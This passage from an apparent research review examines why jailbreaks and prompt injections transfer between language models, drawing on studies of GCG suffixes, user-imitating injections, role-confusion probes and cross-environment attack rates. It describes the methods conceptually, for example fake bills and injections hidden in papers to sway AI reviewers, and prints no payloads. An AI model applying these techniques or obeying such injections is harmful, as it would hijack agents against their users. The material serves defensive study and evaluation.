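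Highly similar pairs of models never showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for strong transfer. Training some models to imitate others' answers to harmless requests made the models more similar and made jailbreaks transfer better between them, so similarity appears to be a cause of transfer.

The link was strongest among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six, and three of them were Llama models of the same size. Angell and colleagues also averaged the two directions of transfer for each pair of models, so their results can't explain why attacks transfer better in one direction than the other.

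Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, found a less consistent pattern, also for jailbreaks. They studied optimised suffixes, strings of tokens that a program finds by trial and error and adds to the end of a harmful request. They tested 13 models from three families. Within a family, suffixes transferred better between more similar models, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Between families, the correlation was −0.34, so suffixes transferred somewhat better between less similar models. Three other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

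The two studies used different attacks and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the evidence conflicts on whether attacks transfer between model families, which matters to a company that wants to know whether attacks on GPT models will work on Claude.

Wertheizer and colleagues also built a defence that trains a model to represent harmful prompts differently from another model. It cut the success rate of transferred attacks on Mistral-7B from 36% to about 1%. This drop doesn't by itself show that similarity causes transfer, because the training also pushed the model directly towards refusing. When the researchers removed the part of the training that reduces similarity, the success rate fell to zero, even though Mistral's representations of harmful prompts were about twice as similar to the other model's as with the full defence (0.58 compared with 0.28). Mistral then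 refused many more harmless requests, so the removed part was useful, but it wasn't needed to stop the attacks.

For agents, the closest test is *ChatInject* (2025), which used injections that imitate role tags. Model families write these tags in different formats. In AgentDojo, injections in a foreign format hijacked a model more often when that format resembled the model's own. But this compares the models' tag formats, not their representations. Dissimilar families may also share some weaknesses. In the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues found that forging the model's own reasoning was among the three best strategies against OpenAI's, Anthropic's and open models. No one has tested whether similar representations predict how well injections transfer between agents.

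### Attacks on the input and attacks on representations

Two models can behave alike while working differently inside. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that this explains why some attacks transfer between models and others don't. Attacks on the input, such as altered pixels or text, can transfer because every model receives the same input. Attacks that directly alter a model's representations generally don't, because each model organizes them differently.

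Their proof uses two imaginary networks. The first turns an input *x* into a list of *H* numbers, φ(x), which is its representation. It then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

output = w · φ(x)

The second network has the same representation, but rotated, so the same information is spread differently over the *H* numbers. Its weights are rotated to match, so the two rotations cancel and both networks give the same output for every input.

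If two networks always agree, an attacker's change to the input that causes a mistake in one causes the same mistake in the other, so the attack transfers perfectly.

Now suppose the attacker adds a change directly to the first network's representation. The most damaging change of a given size points in the same direction as the weights *w*. The second network has rotated its weights, so the same change no longer lines up with them. The share of the damage that carries over equals the cosine of the angle between the change and the second network's weights. For a random rotation, the cosine is as likely to be negative as positive, so half the time the attack pushes the second network's output the wrong way. Ignoring the sign, its average size is about:

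transfer ratio ≈ √(2 ÷ (π × H))

For a representation of 4,096 numbers, a common size in language models with seven or eight billion parameters, the average ratio is √(2 ÷ 12,868) ≈ 0.012, so only about 1.2% of the damage carries over on average. The chance that at least a tenth carries over is below three in a billion. Gupta and colleagues describe the damage as falling exponentially as *H* grows, but in their formulas only the chance of strong transfer falls that fast. The average ratio halves when *H* quadruples.

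Their experiments fit the proof. With ten image classifiers of the same design, attacks on the pixels worked almost as well on other classifiers as on the one they were made for, while attacks on the internal layers mostly failed to transfer. They also jailbroke language models by feeding them optimised numbers in place of words. These attacks rarely worked on independently built models, but they did work across 13 versions of one Llama model that differed only in some extra training and whose representations still pointed in nearly the same directions.

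The proof also clarifies what Angell's similarity measure can predict. Rotating all of a model's representations doesn't change which prompts are neighbours, so the two imaginary networks would score as identical even though attacks on representations don't transfer between them. The measure is therefore better suited to predicting whether text attacks transfer.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) studied models that accept pictures as well as text, and reported that optimised images jailbroke every model they were made for. The images failed on other models unless those were "highly similar" to the original targets, and even then transfer was only partial. To explain this, Gupta and colleagues count a picture as an attack on representations. Many of these models pass a picture through an adapter, a component that converts it into the kind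 of numbers the language model uses internally, and each model's adapter does this in its own way. In Gupta and colleagues' tests on 16 such models, jailbreaks written as text did transfer, although the success rate of a single attack ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target.

Schaeffer also led the 2024 study, and the idea that images behave like representations came only after that study's failures, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The failures may also reflect the methods of the time. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a method designed to produce images that work on unseen models.

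An injection in an email is an attack on the input, since every assistant that opens the email reads the same words. The account therefore explains how injections can transfer, but it doesn't predict which ones will. Its proof assumes two networks that behave identically, and a small Qwen model doesn't behave like GPT-5. The GCG injections made on Qwen3-4B were also text, but they almost always failed on GPT-5. For agents that work from screenshots, the account suggests that an attack hidden in the pixels would transfer poorly, while visible words in the same screenshot might transfer well. Gupta and colleagues did not test this on agents.

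### The dispute over universal suffixes

Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks on image classifiers exploit patterns that people can't see but that many models have learned. The closest equivalent in text is an optimised suffix that looks like gibberish.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG, a method for optimising jailbreak suffixes. They reported that suffixes optimised on small open models, mainly Vicuna, worked up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Claude. They suggested that the GPT models might be more vulnerable because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. That would fit Ilyas's account, in which models that learn from similar data have similar weaknesses. But Claude may simply have been harder to jailbreak, whichever model the suffixes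 came from.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on 13 open models. They made three suffixes from each of three sets of source models used in the 2023 study and measured how much these raised the share of harmful answers. The suffixes worked on some models, but the average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. All three had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons of better and worse answers. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

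Suffixes made on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. This is weak evidence that closely related models have different weaknesses, because the suffixes barely worked even on the models they were made on, so there was little effect to transfer. Those made on the larger model raised its share of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average.

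Meade and colleagues deny that GCG reliably finds transferable suffixes, but not that such suffixes exist. *SlotGCG* (2026) reported that a modified method, using only Vicuna-7B as its source, produced jailbreaks that transferred to a range of models about as well as the 2023 suffixes or better. How widely such suffixes transfer therefore depends on the method as well as the target.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, examined what suffixes do inside a model. They relied on earlier work showing that models have a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that makes them refuse when it is strong and comply when it is suppressed. They made 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models. The further a suffix pushed a model away from refusing, the more often it worked on requests it wasn't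 made for. An increase of one standard deviation in this push multiplied the odds of success by 4 to 35, depending on the model. The push also helped predict which suffixes from Llama 3.2 would work on Qwen2.5. Too few suffixes from Qwen2.5 worked on Llama 3.2 to tell whether the same was true there.

So these strings have a common effect, though they look like noise to a person. This supports the idea that jailbreaks exploit something models share. But it may have little bearing on injections, because the actions they try to trigger often break no safety rule, so there is no refusal to suppress.

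### Readable injections

Attacks that rely on meaning often keep more of their success rate when used on other models than unreadable strings do. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) compared the two using direct injections, which the attacker types to the model, with Qwen2.5 as the source model. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

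| Attack | Qwen2.5 (source) | Qwen2 | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable strings (GCG) | 59 | 21 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Readable texts evolved by a program (AutoDAN) | 38 | 28 | 30 | 22 | 22 |
| Texts by human experts | 73 | 59 | 33 | 19 | 0 |
| The study's own texts, before refinement | 58 | 61 | 44 | 37 | 23 |
| The same method, after refinement on Qwen2.5 | 72 | 65 | 44 | 44 | 23 |

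The unreadable strings lost nearly all their success outside the Qwen family, as they did against agents in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. AutoDAN's texts were less successful on the source model but kept more than half of that success on every target model. Refining the study's own texts on Qwen2.5 raised their success rate there from 58% to 72% but made no difference on GPT-4o-mini, so whatever worked on GPT-4o-mini was already in the starting texts.

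The experts' texts were readable but failed completely on GPT-4o-mini, so readability alone was not enough for an attack to transfer. The ranking also changed with the task. In a separate test of transfer between tasks, the experts' texts succeeded on GPT-4o-mini 32% of the time and AutoDAN's only 2%. Some attacks on agents also failed to transfer between models. The Arena's organisers published 95 contestant attacks that had hijacked Qwen but worked on none of the closed models.

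One part of Ilyas's explanation, that attacks exploit cues that help a model in ordinary use, fits readable injections well. The payment details in the fake bills that hijacked GPT-5 are one such cue. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a case in which GPT-5 flagged that the account number looked wrong and asked for confirmation, but still used the details in its work.

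A person can read these cues too and might also believe the fake bill, whereas the patterns in Ilyas's experiments were hidden from people. The evidence from agents is therefore still consistent with attacks exploiting useful cues, but it gives little support to the idea that they exploit hidden patterns. The prediction about training data is untested because these studies did not compare how much data the agents' models shared.

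### Strong attacks and sensitive targets

Tramèr and colleagues' work on nearby boundaries suggests that attacks that succeed by a wide margin should transfer more often than those that barely succeed. Angell's results on jailbreaks fit this prediction. A prompt that consistently drew harmful answers from one model was more likely to work on another, at least when the two models were similar.

Figures from agents show a different pattern. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, the GCG injections that were more reliable on the source model, Qwen3-4B, transferred less well. Injections built for a single pair of tasks succeeded in 61.3% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, compared with 47.5% for universal ones. On Qwen3-32B, the single-pair injections succeeded in 24.7% of attempts and the universal ones in 36.0%.

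This test is imperfect because the two types of injection differ in more than how often they succeed on the source model. A better test would compare injections of the same type, some of which hijack the source model nearly every time and some only occasionally. The Arena's rerun can't provide that comparison because it included only one attempt per attack on each model.

Demontis and colleagues' formula has two parts, the target's sensitivity and the alignment of the two models' gradients. Sensitivity carries over to language models only loosely. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes transferred more easily to models that had learned safety only by copying example answers than to models with preference training. Among agents, too, a target's general weakness explains much of the transfer to it. But these studies looked at how easy a model is to attack. They did not measure sensitivity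 as the formula defines it, which is how steeply the model's loss rises when the input changes slightly.

Gradient alignment has even less support. People who write injections by hand don't calculate gradients, and the developers of closed models don't reveal them. Gradients may not matter much even to automated attacks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* compared GCG, which uses the source model's gradient to choose tokens, with a version that chose tokens at random. On Qwen3-4B, in the Slack and workspace environments, the random version succeeded in about 33% of attempts and GCG in about 25%. If the gradient doesn't help an attacker hijack the source model, its alignment with another model's gradient is unlikely to explain why injections transfer. However, this result comes from one small model, and none of this research directly measured gradient alignment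 between agents.

### Robust sources or selected attacks?

Springer and colleagues found that attacks built using slightly robust image classifiers transferred better than attacks built using ordinary ones. In the Arena, attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other models, which looks similar but came about in a different way.

In the vision experiments, a program calculated each attack from the source network, so making the network more robust changed the attacks. In the Arena, people wrote the attacks, and the model only determined which ones succeeded. Opus was the hardest model to attack, so attacks that succeeded against it would be unusually strong and would work on most other models, even if Opus had no influence on how people wrote them. If contestants also tried attacks on Opus that had already worked on other models, the successful attacks on Opus would be even more likely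 to transfer.

TRAP shows that selection alone can produce the pattern. Korgul and colleagues used the same injections on every model, so the injections were not tailored to GPT-5. Those that worked on GPT-5 still transferred at an average rate of 82.5%, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

Suffixes made on robust models can lose their advantage in transferring to other models when they are selected less strictly. Meade and colleagues kept the best suffix from each search even if it didn't work on the model it was made on. They found that suffixes from the resistant, preference-trained models didn't transfer consistently to other models. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on the less resistant Qwen2.5 than Qwen2.5's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2, but Qwen2.5 was also the most easily jailbroken of their four models, which could explain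 the difference.

Automated attackers can produce the same asymmetry. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) studied injections hidden in scientific papers to get better scores from AI reviewers. A program refined the attacks against a simulated reviewer. Attacks refined against GPT-5 raised its scores by 2.23 points, DeepSeek's by 2.72 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.19. Attacks refined against DeepSeek raised GPT-5's scores by only 0.15. The first attack tried on DeepSeek worked so well that the program usually stopped after about one round, without searching for stronger attacks.

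GPT-5 also generated the attacks in its own set, so some of the difference may be because GPT-5 writes better attacks. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, universal injections written by GPT-5-mini succeeded in 10.7% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, compared with 45.2% for those written by GPT-5.

Springer's results predict that attacks developed on a very robust model should transfer less well to ordinary models, while simple selection doesn't predict this decline. The Arena doesn't show it either, since Opus was the hardest model to hijack and the attacks that worked on it transferred most widely. Perhaps no current agent is robust enough for the decline to appear. Researchers could test this by training one model to several levels of resistance, running the same automated attacker against each version and comparing how well the resulting injections transfer.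 Without such an experiment, selection is the simpler explanation for the pattern among agents.

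## Do models share a failure to tell whose words they are reading?

Ye and colleagues suggest that models judge the source of a text by its style, an explanation that is specific to prompt injection, unlike those from image classifiers. In what they call role confusion, a hijacked agent has mistaken the attacker's words for those of someone it should obey. If most language models make this mistake, text that sounds like a user could hijack many of them, however much they differ in other ways.

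There is good evidence that models, including closed ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, misjudge whose words they are reading. But the cues that mislead one model may not mislead another, and some successful injections don't seem to depend on this mistake.

### Role probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's internal activity. Probing for roles is tricky because in ordinary conversations, text with a user tag also sounds like a user. A probe trained on such conversations might learn to recognise the style rather than the effect of the tag.

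Ye and colleagues avoided this by wrapping each passage of ordinary web text in turn in tags for system text, user text, tool output, the model's reasoning and its answers. The words were identical in every version, so the probe could learn only how a tag changes the model's internal activity. The trained probe then gives the probability that a token belongs to each role.

They tested the probes on four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, using 200 conversations. Each model read the conversations once with correct tags and once with everything tagged as tool output, as an agent would see a user-like command on a web page. The table gives the average probabilities for text that users had written.

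| Model | "User", with user tags | "User", with tool tags | "Tool", with tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the tag lowered the "user" probability by only 3 to 12 points. If tags determined how a model represents text, the middle column would be close to zero. The probes had learned nothing about style, so if they respond to it, a user's style and a user's tag must change the model's internal activity in similar ways.

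Position seems to mark text as a system message, much as style marks text as a user's. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the input registered almost entirely as system text, while a genuine system message that started 100 tokens later scored about 5% as system text.

The exact percentages may not be reliable. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, call the original probes inconsistent. They trained more than 100 versions of these probes for each of two models, and even the best version was worse than their own probes, which they trained on whole conversations, at detecting injections that imitate a user.

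*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) also tested role probes, using attacks and harmless text with matching templates. In this test, which the paper describes as exploratory, the probes had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.82 on two open models. AUROC is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. But the newer probes that Edelman and colleagues built also detect role confusion, so these doubts concern how large it is more than whether it exists.

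### From confusion to hijacking

If role confusion causes hijacking, agents should obey the commands that register most strongly as the user's. Ye and colleagues tested this in 1,000 runs of an agent that used gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page. Each page contained the same planted command to send out a private file. Only the text around the command varied, with 212 versions that attributed it to the user, to a tool, or to no source. Before the agent replied, the researchers measured how strongly the command registered as user text, and they grouped the runs by that score. The attack succeeded in 2% of runs in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest.

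Versions that presented the command as the user's might have worked better for some other reason, so the researchers also adjusted for the source that each version claimed. The score still predicted success, and they estimated that the odds of a hijacking were about 1.8 times as high when the score was ten percentage points higher. This result covers only one model, and some other property of the wording could have raised both the score and the success rate.

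Another of their experiments, which used jailbreaks that imitate a trusted role, comes closer to showing a cause. When a program rewrote these texts in neutral language but kept their arguments, the average success rate across six models fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the probability that the text belonged to the imitated role fell from 79% to 29%. Replacing the arguments with absurd ones made little difference (60% compared with 63%). The models evidently responded to who seemed to be speaking rather than to the quality of the argument.

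The same kind of imitation hijacked agents in 56% to 70% of attempts, depending on the model. It also jailbroke models from three other developers 74% to 92% of the time, so the weakness isn't limited to one company's training. But rewriting a text changes more than its apparent source, so a cleaner test would keep the words the same and change the role the model internally assigns to them.

### Editing the role inside the model

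Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Readable Before Actionable*, mainly on two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first trained a probe for what they call source role, which is whether the model is meant to carry out a command or only read it. For instance, a user might ask the model to do a sum, or to summarise a note that contains the same sum. The probe had AUROCs of 0.924 on Qwen and 0.918 on Llama, even though quotation marks went with one role in its training data and with the other in the test. A classifier given only surface features such as length and punctuation did no better than guessing (0.508).

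This is consistent with the finding that models overlook role tags, because in these prompts the user says plainly what to do with the command and no one imitates another speaker. The probe shows that models represent the difference between an order and a quotation, but it doesn't show that they keep track of that difference when an attacker tries to obscure it.

The researchers used activation patching to find where the signal affects behaviour. This involves running the model on one input, copying its internal activity at one layer and one token, and pasting it into a run on a different input. If the output changes, the copied activity matters at that point. In one test, they copied activity from requests for the weather into requests for a calculation. Patching at layer 16 of Qwen's 28 layers never changed the model's choice of tool, while patching at layer 18 changed it every time.

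They then copied only the activity along the role direction, the pattern that distinguishes orders from quotations. This changed 82% of choices at layer 18, while copying the rest of the activity changed 4%. At layer 16 and earlier, copying the role part never changed a choice, although a probe could already detect the role there.

It's odd that this worked, because both requests in each pair were genuine user instructions and should have differed in the tool they needed but not in their role. The role direction apparently also carries information about which tool to use. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't isolate role.

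Their tests on attacks are more relevant. Weakening the role direction lowered the attack success rate on simple prompts from 46% to 26%, but on 240 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack environment, it only lowered the rate from 34.6% to 33.8%, about the same as weakening a random direction. Weakening a different direction, derived by comparing Slack runs where the attack succeeded with runs where it failed, lowered the rate to 21.2%. If agents were hijacked mainly because they mistook data for instructions, weakening the role direction should have prevented more of the Slack attacks. This is evidence against role confusion as the main cause, but it doesn't refute it, because the role signal may look different in a realistic task than in the simple prompts used to find it.

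The layer where a signal is clearest may be a poor place to edit it. The role direction separated hijacked runs from resisted ones better at layer 24 (AUROC 0.84) than at layer 20 (0.73). But in a separate set of attacks on Qwen, 54% still succeeded after an edit at layer 24, compared with 31% after one at layer 20.

Effective edits also transferred poorly between channels, the routes by which outside text reaches an agent. An edit derived from tool outputs cut the success of attacks through simple tool outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but barely affected attacks through Slack or the agent's saved memory. Edits derived from Slack and from memory worked on their own channel and did much less elsewhere. The role signal itself depended little on the channel, since removing the activity that identified the channel lowered the AUROC for role only from 0.972 to 0.958. Models may therefore represent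 source similarly across channels but act on it differently in each. That might help explain why an attack can succeed in one environment and fail in another on the same model, but nobody has tested it.

### Noticing the injection and obeying it anyway

Another interpretation is that models detect that something is wrong but follow the injected instructions anyway. The main evidence comes from Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They trained probes on eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection, using the model's internal activations from before it began its reply. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on attacks, tasks and system messages that were not in their training data.

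On two of the models, the researchers had a language model rewrite injections until they hijacked the agent, and the probes still detected these successful attacks almost perfectly. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap. When they inserted a short warning about injections into the model's reasoning each time the probe raised an alarm, the attack success rate on difficult AgentDojo cases fell from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B. Inserting the warning at every step, without the probe, worked about as well. These models could evidently identify and ignore the planted text once a warning prompted them to look for it.

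But a probe could detect an injection even if the model treats it as the user's words. The model would only need to represent that the tool result contains an order. The researchers compared the probes with 128 descriptions of what they might be detecting. On two of the three larger Qwen models, the best match was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. "Prompt-injection risk is present" was not the best match on any model. The high AUROCs could therefore mean that the models recognize who wrote an order, or only that there is one.

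*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a study of conflicts between system messages and users, has a similar ambiguity. Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the system message in only 10% of conflicts, but a probe could predict which side would win with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a prediction based on the type of conflict and the wording style. This shows that the model's choice can be detected before it replies, but not that the model represented which side should have won. As in the work on patching, the direction that best separated the outcomes was of little use for changing them. Steering the model along it raised obedience to the system message from 13% to just 16%, while a different direction raised it to 53%.

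The most direct test is to ask the model who wrote a passage. Edelman and colleagues did this with Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, using 1,000 conversations for each. Neither model misattributed any ordinary tool output. When the tool output contained an injection that imitated the user, both models misattributed part of it every time. Across several settings, the models misattributed a passage only when it came from an injection that they also followed.

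A model's answers about itself aren't fully reliable, because an instruction added to the injection could make the models answer that everything came from a tool. The probes still detected the confusion in those cases. The evidence therefore suggests that models are confused about whose words they are reading, rather than knowingly disobeying, when an attack imitates the user. There is little evidence here about attacks that don't imitate anyone.

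### Recognising the source or recognising the attack

The dispute affects how to interpret a good test result. Suppose an agent reads a web page that tells it to upload a file of passwords, and it refuses. Ye and colleagues give two possible reasons. The agent may have recognised that the command came from the web page, in which case it would ignore any command there, however the attacker phrased it. Or it may have memorised the attack after seeing many requests for password files in training, in which case an unfamiliar request might get through. Only recognising the source would protect the agent reliably against new attacks and in new environments.

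They conclude that current models mostly rely on memorisation. One reason they give is that models with nearly perfect scores on standard injection tests still fail against people who can keep trying. They add that memorisation has a drawback even when it works, because a model that distrusts every upload will also distrust uploads its user wants.

Claude Opus 5 resisted nearly all the fixed attacks in Anthropic's July 2026 results, but Edelman and colleagues hijacked it in every attempt when they ran it in a simple test environment with injections that imitated the user. The attackers had some advantages, since they asked for things a user might plausibly want and could insert any characters they liked, which many real tools would prevent. In AgentDojo, the same kind of attack failed on Opus 5 with the benchmark's usual format for tool results but worked with another common format.

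Another possibility, besides perception and memorisation, is that an agent checks whether an action helps with what its user wanted, and skips it if not, whoever seems to be asking. The probe comparisons by Dong and colleagues hint at this. On the three models that were hardest to hijack, the signal was best described as a risk that injected instructions were influencing the model's planned response. The average attack success rate was 1.6% on these models and 13.6% on the other five. This is only an association, and it comes from just eight models.

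Training can also partly succeed, teaching a model to ignore one misleading cue but not to rely on the genuine tag. Edelman and colleagues found this in Qwen3.5-27B with two kinds of training. When they trained it to identify the source of text that merely sounded like another role, its accuracy on new examples of this kind rose from 0% to 100%, so it hadn't just memorised particular texts. But its accuracy stayed at 0% on text that imitated Qwen's own message format, and rose to only 36% on imitations of other formats. When they instead trained it on imitated formats, its accuracy on text that merely sounded like another role did not improve.

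### Why separately built models might share the weakness

Role confusion is possible only because models read text from every source as a single sequence, but that doesn't make it inevitable. Genuine role tags use special tokens that outside text can't contain, so a model only has to look back to the most recent tag to identify the source of the text it is reading. Edelman and colleagues proved that a network with two layers can follow this rule without error, and current models have dozens. Something about training must therefore explain why models don't learn the rule.

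One possible cause is that models learn about role tags late. According to Ye and colleagues, early users wrote labels such as "User:" into their prompts by hand. Developers later replaced these with formal tags and added more roles as they needed them. By the time a model sees those tags in training, it has read an enormous amount of text without them, in which it could tell who was speaking only from the words and the context. It may keep relying on those cues after it encounters the tags.

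Edelman and colleagues reproduced this in 64 copies of a very small, two-layer model. They trained the models first on artificial conversations that mostly had no markers between speakers, then on conversations with reliable tags. The models still judged the speaker mainly by the content. After further training on examples with misleading content, they switched to structural cues but couldn't tell genuine tags from imitations.

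Dong and colleagues found the signal for injections in two Qwen models that had not yet gone through instruction training, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945. So these models had picked up something relevant to injection before developers taught them to behave as assistants. It is still conjecture that this early learning causes the later confusion.

The conversations used in later training may also contribute to this failure. In ordinary examples, the user's words have user tags and also sound like a user. A model would give the same answers on such data whether it followed the tags or the style, so the training doesn't favor either. Style is a useful but non-robust feature, in the terms Ilyas and colleagues used for image classifiers, because it predicts the source well until somebody fakes it.

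This reasoning would apply to any developer whose training data has few misleading examples, which would explain why models from different companies make similar mistakes. But the evidence that similar instruction data produces a shared weakness is indirect, because outsiders can't inspect the data behind closed models, and none of these studies trained one full-sized model on several kinds of instruction data to see whether the confusion changes.

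### A shared weakness with different cues

Models don't all rely on the same cues. Edelman and colleagues tested style and structure separately by asking models whether a passage came from a tool. Imitated structure fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content rarely did. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by misleading content than by imitated structure. The results changed with the wording of the question, so the ranking of models on each cue is uncertain.

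In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found similar variety among 14 open models given conflicting instructions, with no attacker involved. They kept the text of each instruction the same and changed only its position, its role tag and the written label describing it. Over almost 1.9 million replies, Qwen 3 models tended to follow whichever message came later, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed the developer's message.

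Laddha and colleagues found that all 14 models shared a weakness, in that they gave more weight to a written label than to a message's real role. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or a place to save a file, every model followed an operator's policy less often when it came as a genuine system message than when it came as a user message with a label naming the operator. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The models differed in what they followed instead.

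This combination fits the uneven transfer of injections between models. We would expect an attack that imitates one cue to work only on models that use that cue, and an attack that imitates several to be harder for any model to resist. Edelman and colleagues found that injections imitating both the user's style and the structure of a message hijacked five of six closed models in at least 98% of attempts, and the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 72.5%.

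Role confusion might also help explain why attacks that succeed on robust models transfer so widely. Perhaps a robust model treats text as the user's only when several cues agree. Any attack that got past it would then also work on models that need fewer cues. But nobody has measured role confusion for the Arena's attacks, and differences in attack strength would produce the same pattern.

### Injections that imitate nobody

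Role confusion doesn't obviously apply to the fake bills that hijacked GPT-5. An agent can correctly identify a document as the source of the payment details and still be wrong to trust it. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their probes can't detect injections that don't imitate a role. We don't know what share of successful injections depends on confusion about the source, so we can't tell how much of the transfer between models this confusion explains.

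Another gap in the evidence is that these studies did not look inside the largest models. Ye and colleagues probed nothing larger than 120 billion parameters, and Yu and colleagues edited models with fewer than ten billion. Size may matter, but not in a consistent way. In the Qwen-2.5 family, attack success rose from 32% on the smallest model to 47% on the 7-billion-parameter model, then dipped to 42.5% on the 14-billion-parameter model. In the Gemma 4 family, Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that putting an instruction in the system message made no real difference to the smallest model but had a large effect on the 31-billion-parameter model, so some larger models may be more sensitive to roles. Outside researchers can observe confusion in the largest closed models only through behaviour, and only the developers can check whether the same thing is happening inside.

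## Does a model's resistance in one environment predict its resistance in another?

A model's resistance to injection in one environment roughly predicts how it will compare with other models elsewhere, but poorly predicts how often attacks will succeed there. A company can use that rough comparison to choose between two models for its email agent, but to decide whether an agent may make payments unsupervised, it needs to know how often attacks would succeed.

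### Three kinds of agent in one competition

In the Arena, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents that call tools, 3.13% on agents that operate a screen and 2.51% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents did better because the organisers took the coding conversations from real sessions, which may resemble the data in models' safety training. But each kind of agent had its own scenarios and harmful goals, and only eight scenarios involved a screen. The differences may therefore come from the scenarios the organisers happened to write.

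Most models were weakest when calling tools, but the most and least resistant models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were exceptions. Dziemian and colleagues name only Opus as an exception, although their figures for Gemini show the same pattern. The attack success rate was 0.6% with tool-calling agents and 1.1% with screen-operating ones for Opus, and 8.9% and 16.2% for Gemini. Both models' rates nearly doubled, so attacks worked about 15 times as often on Gemini as on Opus in either setting. Someone who had tested only tool-calling agents could have predicted which of the two models was safer on a screen, and by what factor, but would have underestimated the risk of both.

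Most pairs of models are much closer together than these two, and small differences are more likely to reverse between environments. In a separate test of browser agents, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Without added safeguards, the attack success rate was 8.0% for Opus 4.5, 12.0% for Haiku 4.5 and 13.8% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus was the most resistant, as in the Arena, but Haiku and Sonnet swapped places. With roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per model, the 1.8-point gap between Haiku and Sonnet could easily be chance.

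### Coding and computer use

A model's resistance can differ between environments far more than it did in the Arena. VentureBeat reported that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, attacks in a coding environment never succeeded, even with 200 attempts. On a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

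These last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use tests. If these tests also used 14 scenarios, the safeguards stopped a persistent attacker in three of them, and the attacker failed in three others even without safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded in practically all of the scenarios within 30 tries. The same model can therefore be easy to hijack in one screen-based task and very hard in another.

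VentureBeat attributes the contrast to moving the same attack from one environment to the other. But in Anthropic's later tests, at least, coding and computer use have separate scenarios, and the attacker trains on each set. The gap between their results therefore depends on the attacker's skill in each environment as well as the model's resistance.

By September 2026, coding had become the weaker environment for some Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, then its most capable model, compares four models in three environments. The coding and computer-use tests use Shade, Gray Swan's attacking agent, which makes 200 attempts in each of 40 coding and 14 computer-use scenarios. Anthropic also reports results for a stronger version of Shade on the same coding scenarios. The browser test makes ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, using attacks that red-teamers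 developed against the older Opus 4.7. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded with step-by-step reasoning on and injection-specific safeguards off.

| Model | Coding, earlier Shade | Coding, stronger Shade | Computer use | Browser use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26 | 56.87 | 0.07 | 2.64 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70 | 86.87 | 2.50 | 6.04 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68 | 90.93 | 0.18 | 2.09 |
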